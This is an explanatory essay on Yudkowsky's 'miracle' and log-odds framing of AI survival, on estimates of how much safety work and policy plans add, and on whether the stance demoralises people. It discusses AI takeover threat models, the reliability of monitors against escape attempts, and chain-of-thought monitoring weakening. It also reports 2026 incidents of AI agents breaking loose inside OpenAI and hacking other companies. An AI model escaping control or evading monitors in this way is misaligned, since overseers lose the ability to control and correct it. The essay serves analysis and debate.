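Yudkowsky wanted people to be ready for positive surprises in general, and told them not to rely on one convenient surprise. Miracles, as the term was used in the September 2021 chat, are facts that make survival easier than his model predicts. A miracle might be a training method that works better than he expects, or a government that acts sooner. Miracles need not be unlikely, since people who know that their model contains many errors can expect some of those errors to have made survival look harder than it is.

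Many people took "miracle" in its everyday sense. When Bensinger quoted the chat in April 2022, he added a note that the word meant a "surprising positive model violation", not a good event of negligible probability. The AI researcher Richard Ngo had understood it in the everyday sense in a 2021 debate with Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky pointed out that he had kept adding reminders to prepare for a miracle. Ngo replied that the word suggested such a tiny probability that he had not taken this as practical advice.

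Ngo then asked whether the chance of a miracle saving humanity was more or less than 10%. "Less," Yudkowsky answered, adding that this had more to do with how unprepared people seemed to be to use a miracle than with the chance of one happening. Ngo's record of the debate mixes quotations with summaries, and Yudkowsky had not checked it, but it marks this answer as his exact words.

### Readiness and log-odds

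Yudkowsky's answer contains two probabilities, the chance that a miracle happens and the chance that people could use it if it did:

chance of being saved = chance of a miracle × chance of being ready for it

He gave no figure for either probability. Suppose a miracle has a 5% chance of happening and people have a 2% chance of being able to use it if it does. The chance of being saved is then 0.1%. If people raise their readiness to 4%, the chance doubles to 0.2%, which adds one bit.

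Better preparation helps only in the worlds where Yudkowsky's expectations are wrong, but each doubling of readiness still doubles humanity's overall chance of survival, which adds about one bit of log-odds. If people in this example were certain to make use of a miracle, the chance of survival would be 5%, about 5.7 bits above the starting point. Any further gain would have to come from making a miracle more likely, for instance by trying more research ideas.

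People can prepare for one kind of miracle or for many at once. Suppose the 5% chance of a miracle is split among five kinds, each with a 1% chance, and people are 2% ready for each. A good general-purpose research team might raise readiness to 4% for all five, which adds one bit. Someone preparing for only one kind would have to raise readiness for it from 2% to 12% to add the same amount.

The formula assumes that a miracle saves nobody who is unprepared, which may be wrong. If alignment turned out to be very easy, companies might succeed without trying hard. Suppose one-fifth of miracles need no preparation. The chance of survival is then 1% from those miracles, plus 2% of the remaining 4%, or 1.08%. Doubling readiness raises this to 1.16%, which is nearly the same gain in percentage points as before, but only a tenth of a bit. So two people who agree about the chance of a miracle can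 disagree by a factor of ten about the chance of survival, and about how many bits they would gain by doubling readiness.

Yudkowsky thought hardly any miracle would work by itself, because applying one takes time. In 2021 he imagined a leading company that finds a way to align its system but needs many months to carry it out. If researchers had already published most of what it takes to build AGI, a rival would need only about three more months to build its own. He therefore wanted developers to stop publishing their research well before AGI looked close, and to share sensitive ideas internally only with the people who needed them, because he thought a secret known to 150 employees would get out.

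Extra time also makes a miracle more likely. Introducing the 2021 chat, Yudkowsky wrote that it is better for the world to end a year later than immediately, because "maybe the horse will sing". In the old story, a condemned man wins a year's reprieve by promising to teach the king's horse to sing, and reasons that a lot can happen in a year. If a miracle has a 1% chance of happening in any given year, it has a 4.9% chance of happening within five years and a 5.9% chance within six. If readiness stays the same, the extra year adds about a quarter of a bit to the log-odds of survival.

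But some ways of gaining time reduce readiness. When a participant suggested stirring up public fear of AI research, Yudkowsky worried that frightened people would then block any project that could use the miracle. The participant thought this was possible but not nearly certain. If the delay raised the chance of a miracle from 5% to 6% and the fear cut readiness from 2% to 1.5%, the chance of being saved would fall from 0.1% to 0.09%.

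### What people were supposed to prepare

In the 2022 thread, Bensinger advised people to prepare for a miracle by looking for new approaches to alignment and settling the field's large disagreements. He also wanted them to think more clearly about AI, talk about it openly and honestly, and help machine-learning researchers and other academics do the same. He advised working out in advance which miracles are plausible, what evidence would show that one had happened, and how to respond. He suggested making the young nonprofit Redwood Research world-class at running machine-learning experiments, as an example of a team that could exploit a miracle.

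Yudkowsky had a few ideas for experiments, but he would try them only in a sizeable project that published nothing and employed people he could trust. He thought any miracle would plausibly require such a project, and he knew of none. He would have settled for five people at Anthropic who worked apart from the rest of the company. Another participant thought this sounded possible, because it did not look hard to find five people and pay for the computing power.

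Outsiders have difficulty judging whether such preparations are any good. During MIRI's fundraiser in late 2025, an employee said the institute wants the freedom to try many odd projects that each have a small chance of working. MIRI also aims to keep two years of expenses in reserve. A reader replied that donors still need to know what past projects cost and which ones succeeded. The employee counted MIRI's early theoretical research and its 2025 book as clear successes. The employee thought the research push of 2020 and 2021 had been the right bet but had produced essentially nothing.

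Miracles are also hard to recognise. Ngo asked Yudkowsky to name the least impressive technology that his model strongly ruled out before AGI killed everyone. Yudkowsky's example was an AI that builds a tiny machine or organism able to make two strawberries identical down to the cells. If an AI did this and the world did not end, his model would be wrong. But an AI that could do it would already be about as powerful as the ones he feared, so the evidence would come too late for anyone to prepare.

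He also expected AGI to kill everyone before companies commercialised self-driving cars. Companies now sell driverless rides, so that forecast failed, but it was mostly about regulation holding technology back. A mistake in the model counts as a miracle only if it helps, and this one does not make alignment easier.

In *More Was Possible*, a review of the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Soares, Collier complains that the two men don't revise their views when AI develops differently from what they expected. Yudkowsky doubted for years that neural networks would lead anywhere. Modern AI consists of neural networks that learn from human writing, which carries human values, and Collier thinks this should have changed MIRI's story. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) also object that the book offers parables and analogies where readers would expect evidence.

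A MIRI employee answered that the design of the system had never been central to the argument. They argued that any system powerful enough to do what people want from it would be very hard to make safe, and far harder if its makers grow it through training and don't understand the result. But if few observations can contradict a model, the people who rely on it will find it hard to notice when a miracle has happened.

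### Whether surprises usually make things worse

On the podcast Bankless in early 2023, Yudkowsky used an analogy to illustrate his warning that surprises usually make things worse. People who build a rocket for the first time will be wrong about something, he said, but it would be surprising if their mistake made the rocket "go twice as high, on half the fuel".

In *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*, the AI researcher Quintin Pope (2023) replied that Yudkowsky is less like the engineer in this analogy than like an outside commentator who gives reasons why the rocket is bound to fail. The rocket is less likely to fly if the engineer is wrong about something, but more likely to fly if the commentator is. Pope, who put the chance of doom at about 5%, could think of only one case where a commentator's mistakes would be bad news. The commentator might have started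 with a one-in-a-million chance of success and then found arguments, which turned out to be mistaken, that raised it to 1 in 10,000. But Yudkowsky's arguments mostly point towards doom.

One reader defended the analogy, arguing that engineers rarely solve a technical problem by accident. Another answered that people who judge a problem's difficulty in advance often overlook solutions. For example, they might expect the heat of re-entry to destroy a spacecraft because they haven't thought of better heat-resistant tiles.

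Yudkowsky and Pope can both be right if one is counting surprises and the other is averaging them. Suppose the chance of survival is 0.1%, and 99 out of 100 equally likely surprises would lower it to 0.09%. By conservation of expected evidence, today's estimate must equal the average of the later ones, so the remaining surprise must raise the chance to about 1.1%. Most surprises in this example are bad, but the expected change in the estimate is zero. Someone whose estimate already allows for the usual bad news has no reason to lower it further before that news arrives.

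Pope also doubts that machine learning resembles rocketry. Engineers can often swap neighbouring layers of a language model, combine the changes from several rounds of training or double the model's size, and it still works, whereas a rocket with a fuel tank twice as large would explode. Yudkowsky's sense of what is difficult in machine learning is also not always reliable. In an argument with Christiano, he assumed that generative adversarial networks, a method for training AI to make images, had not worked on the first try. Their inventor, Ian Goodfellow, says they worked within a day. That was a good surprise by Yudkowsky's standards, but it concerned getting a method to work, not controlling a system more capable than its makers.

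In a 2023 interview, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Yudkowsky whether training on human writing gave people a better chance of alignment than evolving AI in a ruthless simulation. Yudkowsky said that it might make success ten times as likely, "0% instead of 0%", and that this doesn't help when the baseline is nearly zero. But he had proposed measuring progress in log-odds to answer almost the same phrase, and on that scale a tenfold increase is worth 3.3 bits, about as many as he had expected from the few projects he hoped for in 2022.

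### Four ways to survive

Looking for good surprises is easier with a list of ways humanity might survive. *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2026) starts from an argument with two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. Destruction here includes near-extinction and a permanent loss of human autonomy. If humanity survives, one of the premises must be false, and the paper describes two main ways each could be false.

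| Survival story | Main obstacle, according to Cappelen and colleagues | Preparation it calls for |
|---|---|---|
| Science proves too hard, so AI never becomes powerful enough | Rapid recent progress, and the money and talent behind it | Very little |
| Humanity bans research on extremely powerful AI | Every country has to agree, though each would gain by continuing | Use accidents, when they happen, to win a ban |
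| Powerful AI has goals that do not lead it to destroy people | Scarce resources and people's plans to control AI create conflict | Cooperate with AI systems so that they are content to coexist |
| People reliably detect and disable dangerous AI | The more powerful the AI, the more reliable the safeguards must be | Prevent accidents and monitor AI systems closely |

The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh notes that this method reverses the usual debate, in which people assume that humanity will survive and then ask how a catastrophe could happen. Yudkowsky reasons about miracles in the same order as the three philosophers, taking destruction as the default and asking what might prevent it.

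Humanity survives if any one of the stories comes true, so the overall chance of survival is at least as high as that of the most likely story. Anyone who puts survival at 0.1% must therefore give each story a chance of 0.1% or less. This is an especially strong claim about the first story, a scientific dead end. People would benefit from a dead end without preparing for it, so a pessimist can't blame poor readiness for the low figure.

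The third story is the most disputed. Cappelen and colleagues expect conflict because companies will train AI workers to pursue long-term goals on behalf of some people and against others. Svarc, in *Defending Alignment*, objects that nation-states also have long-term goals and fight one another, and that this alone is not a strong reason to think they will destroy humanity. Svarc adds that wanting some power does not mean wanting as much as possible. A father needs money and influence to look after his children, but having more money and influence is not always better for him. Cappelen and colleagues reply that people may be unable to deter AI systems far stronger than themselves. They also think that nation-states do pose a serious risk of extinction over thousands of years, the period they have in mind. If Svarc is right, an AI that leaves people alone would not be much of a miracle, and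 Yudkowsky's estimate is too low for a reason unrelated to readiness.

In the fourth story, safeguards against powerful AI might need to be very reliable. A monitor that stops 99.9% of escape attempts has only a 37% chance of stopping all of 1,000 attempts. Preparing for this story may also make the third less likely. If people's plans to control AI are one source of conflict, better tools for disabling AI systems could make it harder to win those systems' cooperation.

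### What has surprised people since 2022

Helpfully, many AI models since 2022 have written out their reasoning in words before they answer. Yudkowsky predicted in 2021 that researchers would be admiring patterns inside a model when they needed to know whether it was plotting to kill them. Readable reasoning sometimes gives them a direct clue, and AI companies were ready to use it and soon built monitors to read it. But the UK AI Security Institute (2026) reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that this safeguard is weakening, because the most advanced models increasingly solve hard problems without writing their reasoning down.

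Yudkowsky has said that he may have been wrong to assume that a halt to large AI training runs had no popular support. In the 2021 chat he said that the world would never shut down its computing industry. He also feared that officials would treat public alarm as a reason to build AGI before anyone else. In March 2023 he called in *Time* magazine for an indefinite worldwide halt. He told Patel the next day that he had thought governments very unlikely to agree, but that friends kept telling him people outside the technology industry were open to the idea.

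In early 2024, MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, announced that the institute would probably put policy and communication ahead of research. He described a bad surprise and a good one. The bad one was that OpenAI's language models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more capable than some people at MIRI had expected. The good one was that the public and policymakers had taken the danger of extinction more seriously than expected. Bourgon still thought the situation bleak, but a little less so than a year earlier. This is only one organisation's judgement of one year.

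MIRI was only partly ready for this. Large donations in 2020 and 2021 meant that it did not need to raise funds again until late 2025, but it had mostly recruited researchers and addressed technical audiences. One staff member publicly disagreed with the change, arguing that MIRI's long-run strength was research that could support regulation. A reader predicted that MIRI would gain little political influence and put people off technical work.

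Preparing a detailed proposal also took time. The MIRI Technical Governance Team published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, on 18 November 2025, more than two and a half years after the *Time* article. The paper contains a draft agreement that governments could adapt, which would limit the scale of AI training and restrict some kinds of AI research. MIRI has since collected statements by the Chinese government and prominent Chinese figures to show that China is willing to discuss such rules.

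The 2025 bestseller *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that anyone who builds a superintelligence with current methods will kill everybody, but that people can still prevent its creation. Yudkowsky and Soares mainly hope for the second survival story, a ban. They no longer want people to attempt alignment at their present level of intelligence. They would rather stop AI development, find ways to make people smarter, and leave alignment to those smarter people. Yudkowsky called this a "Hail Mary" pass, a desperate long shot, and the plan still needs more than one piece of luck.

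Events in 2026 increased support for a ban. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, recount how AI agents started breaking loose inside OpenAI in May, got onto the internet and were hacking other companies by July. This was a bad surprise for technical safety, but also the kind of accident that Cappelen and colleagues want people to use to win a ban. MIRI reports that the heads of AI companies and more than a thousand employees have since called for a possible slowdown. Anthropic has taken some steps of its own, including briefly delaying the training of its next model. These developments have not made MIRI's leaders optimistic. IBTimes UK's *AI Expert Says He Stopped Saving for Retirement* (2026) reports that Soares, now MIRI's president, thinks AI could cause human extinction within the next decade.

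Christiano has changed his position since 2022, when he said that many people in the field thought Yudkowsky wildly overconfident. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Christiano now thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months and wants a pause until alignment and security are in a much better state.

Some people outside MIRI have also begun preparing for events they can't foresee. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, describes a strategy from the US research organisation RAND that recommends the United States keep its options open because much about the next phase of AI is unknown. The strategy proposes spending money now on technology to verify future agreements, on expertise in regulation and on emergency plans for officials to use in a crisis. Preparations like these would help in several of the survival stories. But the strategy also aims to secure an American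 advantage, which could encourage the race that Yudkowsky feared officials would start.

The US Congress was less ready to act. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), members had put forward three major proposals by early December 2026, and none was law. Each would set up a regulator and let the government block dangerous models. One of them, the SAFE AI Act, would also let the government limit how fast AI capabilities grow. But most of its measures would take 18 months to start, and if Christiano's estimate is right, AI systems could have taken over by then.

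## Estimating how much a piece of safety work adds

Someone choosing between a research team, a draft treaty and a delay in training needs a rough estimate of how much each would add to the chance of survival. Paul Christiano thought log-odds were a good unit for this, although he disagreed with most of the 2022 post's factual claims and disliked most of its wording. His main reason was that people who disagree widely about p(doom) can still agree about how many bits something adds. He also thought the unit suited pessimists who want to be ready for good surprises, and he tentatively expected it to help people compare projects.

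### How people can disagree about doom and agree about bits

This surprised one reader, who asked for an example. Christiano imagined that researchers solve ontology identification, the problem of understanding what an AI model knows when its concepts differ from human ones. In his example, the solution looks practical and suggests that other hard problems are easier than people thought. He then guessed how this success might change his and Yudkowsky's estimates of the risk.

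| | Risk before | Risk after | Cut in percentage points | Gain in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | 20% | 10% | 10 | 1.17 |
| Yudkowsky | 99% | 98% | 1 | 1.01 |

Measured in bits, Christiano and Yudkowsky nearly agree on the breakthrough's value, although Christiano estimates that it halves the risk and Yudkowsky that it cuts the risk by about a hundredth. Christiano thought people were confusing how much something helps to solve the problem with whether humanity is so doomed that the help doesn't matter. He thought bits mostly measured the first, and that the real disagreement was about the second.

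Another commenter compared the situation to picking a combination lock in the dark, without knowing how many dials it has. Learning that the first digit is 3 rules out nine of the ten possible digits, which is log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits of progress. Someone who thinks the lock has three dials needs about 6.6 more bits, and someone who thinks it has ten needs about 29.9 more, but they agree on the progress so far. The commenter thought people could agree in the same way about reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give answers that people rate highly, so developers don't have to write out by hand what the model should aim for. A pessimist can count that part of the problem as solved and still expect the remaining parts to kill everyone.

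A third commenter explained the idea without logarithms. Survivors of a plane crash in the ocean know that the shore is to the west but not how far away it is. The optimist expects to swim a few miles, and the pessimist thinks the shore is a thousand miles away and that they will die. They can still agree on how far they have swum and that they should swim west as far as they can. The unknown distance corresponds to the unknown threshold in Thomas Kwa's model.

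### Where the agreement ends

Christiano's breakthrough is worth about 820 million expected lives at his starting point and 82 million at Yudkowsky's, counting only people alive today. Christiano could therefore have reason to accept a larger sacrifice for it than Yudkowsky would, such as a long delay to useful technology.

The example also assumes that the research has already succeeded. People choosing what to fund have to estimate the chance of success, and pessimists usually think it is lower. Suppose Christiano gave the project a 20% chance of working and Yudkowsky gave it 1%. Attempting the project would then be worth about 0.19 bits to Christiano and 0.015 to Yudkowsky, a factor of 13 apart, even though they would agree about the value of the finished result. Yudkowsky's dismissal of Christiano's own schemes was a disagreement about the chance of success.

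Unlike the swimmers, who know which way is west, people working on AI safety often disagree about which direction is progress. OpenAI used reinforcement learning from human feedback to build ChatGPT, whose success drew a lot of money and competition into AI. Someone who thinks the competition did more harm than the method did good would give the method a negative number of bits.

### Microdooms and basis points

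Other people in the field measure changes in plain probability. A microdoom is a reduction of one in a million in the probability of an existential catastrophe, and a basis point is 0.01 percentage points, or 100 microdooms. These units avoid a different disagreement, about how much the future is worth. One person may expect 10²⁰ future lives and another 10⁴⁰, but both can agree that a project averts ten microdooms.

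An Effective Altruism Forum contributor estimated what one career in AI safety achieves, using three models they called extremely naive. All three assume that the risk from AI is above 20% and that about 350 people now work on reducing it.

| Model | Main assumption | Microdooms averted per career |
|---|---|---|
| Diminishing returns | 100,000 people would cut the risk by 20 percentage points, with each new person adding less | 49 for the next person |
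| Unequal contributions | The current 350 people cut the risk by 10 points, and a tenth of them do 90% of the good | 31 for the median person, 286 on average |
| Steady growth | Going from 350 to 10,000 people cuts the risk by 10 points | 10 for each new person |

The figure of 49 microdooms matches a formula in which n people reduce the risk by 20 × ln(n) / ln(100,000) percentage points. Under this formula, the first 350 people have already reduced the risk by about ten points, and the 351st adds about 0.005 points. If all 20 points were instead still to come from hiring beyond 350, a logarithmic curve would give the next person about 100 microdooms. Nobody has measured either reduction, so the result depends mostly on the one the modeller assumes.

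The table below converts plain probability into bits at three levels of p(doom).

| Cut in risk | Bits at 10% p(doom) | Bits at 50% p(doom) | Bits at 99.9% p(doom) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One microdoom | 0.000016 | 0.000006 | 0.0014 |
| 49 microdooms | 0.0008 | 0.0003 | 0.07 |
| One basis point | 0.0016 | 0.0006 | 0.14 |

For someone who puts survival at 0.1%, one bit is only 1,000 microdooms, so about 20 more careers worth 49 microdooms each would double humanity's chance of survival. Hardly anyone that pessimistic would believe this. The same model also makes no sense for someone who puts p(doom) at 10%, since nobody can cut a 10% risk by 20 points. An estimate in microdooms depends on its author's view of the overall risk, which is the problem Christiano hoped bits would avoid.

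One commenter also pointed out that two people can agree about how much a project lowers the risk over the next decade and still disagree by a factor of 100 about how many microdooms it averts, because one of them expects the dangerous period to last 100 times longer.

Basis points appear most often in discussions of money. In 2021 a forum contributor asked how much it would be rational to spend to cut existential risk by one basis point, and suggested, off the cuff, $100 million to $1 billion. Others used various methods, and their answers clustered around $1 billion. One commenter assumed the world was worth $200 trillion and reasoned that people should keep spending until a basis point cost $20 billion. These figures are what people think they should be willing to pay, so they can't be used to estimate how much risk a billion dollars would remove.

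### Estimates for whole policies

Some forecasters have estimated the risk under different policies. In July 2026, the US nonprofit AI Futures Project released *AI 2040*, which describes a plan for delaying superintelligence until 2040. Under it, the United States and China agree to slow down and check each other's compliance. Eli Lifland, one of its six authors, compared this plan with several alternatives. Hamamoto (2026), in *What Is AI 2040?*, lists Lifland's median estimates of the chance of avoiding a takeover by misaligned AI if governments or companies attempt each plan from early 2029. The last two columns compare each plan with Plan D.

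| Plan | Chance of avoiding takeover | Gain in percentage points | Gain in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| D: companies race at nearly full speed | 25% | | |
| C: the leading company spends some of its lead on safety | 40% | 15 | 1.0 |
| C+: domestic regulation buys more time | 45% | 20 | 1.3 |
| B: the US sabotages Chinese AI to lengthen its lead | 50% | 25 | 1.6 |
| A: the US and China agree to a verified slowdown | 72% | 47 | 2.9 |

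Lifland was "very much not confident" in the exact figures but confident that Plan A is much better than Plans B to D. Avoiding a takeover is also not quite the same as surviving. According to the scenario, for example, Plan B carries a high risk of war, and the table doesn't count the people a war would kill.

The gains apply only if somebody carries out the plan, and estimates of that chance for Plan A range from 3% to 15%. A campaign that made Plan A one percentage point more likely, and Plan D one point less likely, would raise the chance of avoiding a takeover by 0.47 percentage points. That is 4,700 microdooms, or about 0.04 bits for someone who initially puts that chance at 25%.

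Christiano's claim can be tested against separate estimates of the chance of avoiding a takeover. Under somewhat looser assumptions, the estimates for Plan D range from Daniel Kokotajlo's 10% to Ryan Greenblatt's 55%, while those for Plan A all fall between 70% and 81%. Moving from D to A is therefore worth at least 4.4 bits to Kokotajlo and at most 1.8 to Greenblatt, so they still disagree about its value when it is measured in bits. An international slowdown brings all the estimates to a similar level, which makes it worth more to people who start out more pessimistic. Bits work best as a shared unit for contributions that leave most of the problem unsolved.

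Researchers can also ask the same experts for forecasts with and without a safeguard. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 general forecasters estimated the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The median expert's estimate was 0.3%, and it rose to 1.5% if AI models gained certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. That rise of 1.2 percentage points lowers the log-odds of avoiding such an epidemic by 2.3 bits. These experts put the chance of avoiding the epidemic near 100%, while Yudkowsky puts the chance of surviving AI near 0%, so they are at opposite flat ends of the curve.

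The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* also covered scenarios in which AI lets 10% or 50% of non-experts make influenza virus. According to the study, the risk would return close to its starting level if developers kept their best models' weights private and protected those models against users' attempts to get around their safety training, and if companies that sell synthetic DNA also screened customers and orders. Nobody has seen these scenarios happen, but experts can draw on the history of epidemics and laboratory accidents, whereas there is much less evidence for estimating the risk of an AI takeover.

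### The value of a delay

Some estimates measure time instead of survival. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reported that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model until at least January over safety and security concerns. Pretraining is the long first stage, when a model learns from a very large body of data. Amodei (2026), who announced the delay in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, thinks the risk of disaster depends on what developers and governments do and is not fixed like the odds of a dice roll.

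*Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), published the day after the announcement, reports the AI Futures Project's estimate that the delay of about six weeks would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Lifland thought this was a slight underestimate. The effect is much smaller than the delay because Anthropic's other research continues.

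Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days before it uses a new frontier model for research on making AI more capable. If it did this throughout the period of rapid progress the project expects, the median delay would be about two weeks for full automation of AI research and four weeks for AI that can do nearly all white-collar work. Amodei's proposed legal minimum of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by 3.5 to 5 months. This assumes, generously, that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model.

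Converting days of delay into a chance of survival requires another assumption, about how much each day adds. In the earlier example of a miracle with a 1% chance each year, an extra year added about a quarter of a bit. At that rate, two or three days add roughly 0.002 bits, which is about one microdoom for someone who puts survival at 0.1%. But Anthropic may make its models safer during the six weeks, and its example may make a longer industry-wide delay easier to arrange. A count of days leaves out both benefits, as well as the possible harm from a less careful rival moving ahead.

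### Why the estimates are hard to check

Nobody can measure how much a safety project adds by rerunning the arrival of advanced AI without it. Humanity's survival would be only weak evidence for one forecast over another. If one person had put the chance of survival at 0.1% and another at 0.2%, survival would favour the second forecast by one bit, while extinction would hardly favour either.

Credit is also hard to divide. Economists sometimes use the Shapley value, which is the average amount a contributor adds across every order in which they could all have joined. In the earlier example, where ten projects together raise a 0.1% chance of survival to 50.6%, the Shapley value gives each project about 5 percentage points. If each team instead claimed the 17 points that humanity would lose without its project, the claims would total more than three times the real gain. One forum contributor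 suggested a more modest estimate that reduces impact in proportion to the number of people or steps that success requires.

A project whose effect might be good or bad creates a further problem for bits. Suppose it is equally likely to double or halve the odds of survival. The possible gain and loss are one bit each, so the average change in log-odds is zero wherever humanity starts. The average change in probability depends on the starting point:

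- From 0.1%, the overall chance of survival rises to 0.125%.
- From 50%, it stays the same.
- From 90%, it falls to 88.3%.

Two people can therefore agree on how many bits the project might gain or lose and still disagree about whether anyone should try it. The pessimist gains from the gamble because they already think the chance of survival is so low that a bad result could reduce it only slightly.

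Estimates can also vary more between people than between projects. Kokotajlo and Greenblatt wrote *AI 2040* together, but their estimates for Plan D are about 3.5 bits apart, while Lifland's estimates for the best and worst plans are only 2.9 bits apart. One person's ranking of several projects is therefore probably more useful than their figure for any one of them, as long as they made the same assumptions for each.

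A reader raised a similar objection to Christiano's estimate that responsible scaling policies could cut AI risk tenfold. Under these policies, companies promise to hold back more capable models until their safeguards are good enough. The reader asked how Christiano could know, and whether the cut was for a decade, a century or all time. It is also unclear how many bits the policies would add, because that depends on the starting risk. A tenfold cut adds 3.6 bits if the risk starts at 20% and 9.8 bits if it starts at 99%.

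Rough estimates may also be too optimistic on average. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in 2011 that people should shrink such estimates towards a sceptical starting view, because the closer GiveWell looked at a charity's figures, the more unjustified optimism it found. Estimates for safety work are harder to check than GiveWell's, since GiveWell can at least learn whether people sleep under the bed nets it funds. The Stanford economist Charles Jones accounted for uncertainty by simulating 10 million combinations of the danger, its timing and the effectiveness of efforts to reduce it. On average, the best level of spending on AI risk was slightly more than 8% of GDP, as Stanford GSB (2026) reported. In about a third of the simulations, the best level was zero, because the risk was negligible or nothing people did would work.

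### Dignity as a substitute for an estimate

A commenter under *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* suggested a way to compare plans without any of these numbers. When every plan looks like a 0% chance of survival, people may still be able to tell which one is more dignified. They should then choose a plan that seems worth four units of dignity over one that seems worth three. The commenter thought the idea depended entirely on whether people can detect differences in dignity more finely than differences in the chance of survival.

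The commenter compared this to debugging. A programmer should fix a bug if they know where it is. If they don't, they can still tidy the code, which may not remove the bug but makes the program easier to understand and the bug easier to find. Publishing honest assessments, keeping good records or holding back some situations to test a model might help in the same way before anyone knows how to solve alignment.

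This rule of thumb works in software partly because programmers have seen many projects, tidy and messy, and learned which habits lead to fewer faults. Nobody has that experience with superintelligence, so a person's sense of what is dignified comes from other fields or from the same theory of AI that produced their p(doom). Yudkowsky could rank careless developers in 2021 because he already had a view of what careful training would involve, and someone who disagreed might rank them differently.

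The ordinary meaning of "dignity" can also distort the ranking. The commenter warned that the word had to mean acting sanely and caring whether humanity survived, not avoiding a fuss or looking respectable. A well-run research programme on a minor problem can easily seem more dignified than an awkward public campaign, even if the campaign has a better chance of slowing a dangerous project.

A ranking also doesn't show how large the differences are. If the AI Futures Project is roughly right, delaying a training run to improve security postpones dangerous AI by a few days, while a messy political compromise could gain several months. Many people would rate the delay well above the compromise because it looks like what a sane company would do.

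## The criticism that the stance demoralises people

Yudkowsky described his proposal as mainly a change of emotional stance, so it fails at its own purpose if it makes people give up. Many readers of the 2022 post thought it would. If they were right, the stance also lowers humanity's chances of survival, because people who give up do less safety work.

### The case for changing the goal

In *MIRI's "Death with Dignity" in 60 seconds*, Cleo Nardo explains the psychological reasoning behind the proposal. Suppose someone cares a great deal about humanity surviving this century but thinks nothing they can do has a decent chance of achieving it. They should still do whatever gives the best chance. In practice, Nardo writes, people in this position often do nothing to help. They lie in bed depressed, or they leave alignment research and spend a technology company's salary on short-term pleasures.

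Nardo sees three ways to avoid demoralisation. People can change their psychology so that hopeless odds no longer stop them, which would be ideal but has proved very hard. They can convince themselves that they could do something that would make survival likely. Or they can change their goal from ensuring humanity's survival to raising the log-odds of it.

Yudkowsky proposed changing the goal because, according to Nardo, this distorts a person's decisions less than a false belief would. Since beliefs depend on one another, someone who forces themselves to believe that an alignment scheme will work may also have to believe that AI systems are easier to understand than they look, and will then make bad predictions about those systems. A person can change their goal without changing their beliefs about AI.

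The new goal is also much easier to reach. Suppose a project has a 50% chance of working and would raise humanity's chance of survival from 0.1% to 0.2% if it did. A researcher who cares only about the final outcome will be disappointed in at least 998 cases out of 1,000, while one who wants to add one bit has an even chance of succeeding. Yudkowsky made the personal reward larger still, promising that anyone who earns humanity one more dignity point will die with "one hundred dignity points".

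Nardo admits that the best plan for the new goal might differ from the best plan for the old one. Jessica Taylor gives an example in which someone who averages log-odds refuses a useful test. Researchers also can't observe how many bits they have contributed, so they have to estimate, and anyone who needs the reward to keep going has a reason to estimate generously. They may deceive themselves about how much they are helping even if they don't deceive themselves about AI.

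Nardo compared the stance to that of soldiers facing awful odds who resolve to fight until their last breath rather than decide that a miracle will save them. He recommended that everyone try the mindset for an hour or two, and thought that people who found it harmful simply wouldn't use it. But readers can stop using the word "dignity" more easily than they can forget the forecast of catastrophe that came with it.

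### Ladish's objection to the name

In *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, Ladish said he thought he and Yudkowsky had the same strategy and differed only in mindset. He found "dying with dignity" depressing because it emphasises dying, and it made him imagine a terminally ill patient who has stopped fighting. He preferred "playing to your outs", the cards that could still win a losing game, because it emphasises playing.

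Ladish also disagreed with Yudkowsky's advice not to invest emotion in survival. He enjoys thinking about how good the future could be, and this helps him get up each morning and work. He thought people could keep hoping while looking honestly at grim probabilities. He had stopped letting his mood follow his forecast, saying he had "detached my grimometer because it wasn't helping me".

Ladish's evidence that the stance does harm was a conversation he'd had the day before with a leading alignment researcher, whose motivation had suffered from Yudkowsky's constant message that everyone's plans will fail. Ladish was fairly sure this effect was real but did not know how large it was. The complaint was about Yudkowsky's verdict on people's plans, so a more cheerful slogan might not have helped. Ladish still wanted Yudkowsky to keep finding flaws in plans.

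He was very confident that "dying with dignity" was counterproductive for him, and somewhat confident that his own proposal, thinking about outs, helped him and people like him. He was not very confident that it would be a better slogan for people in general.

### How readers reacted

The top comment on the 2022 post opened with an obscene rejection of the idea. The anonymous commenter thought that trying to help humanity die with dignity was emotionally "tantamount to giving up", whatever the odds, and expected to fight much less hard for that goal. If humanity survived, they would not want to look back and see that this had been their aim. They preferred to make a careful plan, play rousing anime music and get to work. Another commenter suggested replacing "dignity" with "heroism" throughout the post, and claimed, without citing research, that among people with accurate beliefs, those with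 positive attitudes do better.

The post badly upset some readers. One said that it had brought them to tears and asked MIRI's supporters for guidance on coping. When another commenter reminded everyone that they could face reality without making themselves miserable, a reader replied that they personally could not, and that they were going drinking. The MIT student reported that the post had also turned people away from the field.

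In a separate discussion, a LessWrong user who put p(doom) at about 90% within 20 years described the trap that Nardo had in mind. The user had become too depressed to take another job as stressful as their last one, and didn't want to be so miserable if only a few years were left. They thought it would be "more dignified" to earn a lot of money and donate it, but knowing this had not been enough to get them to do it.

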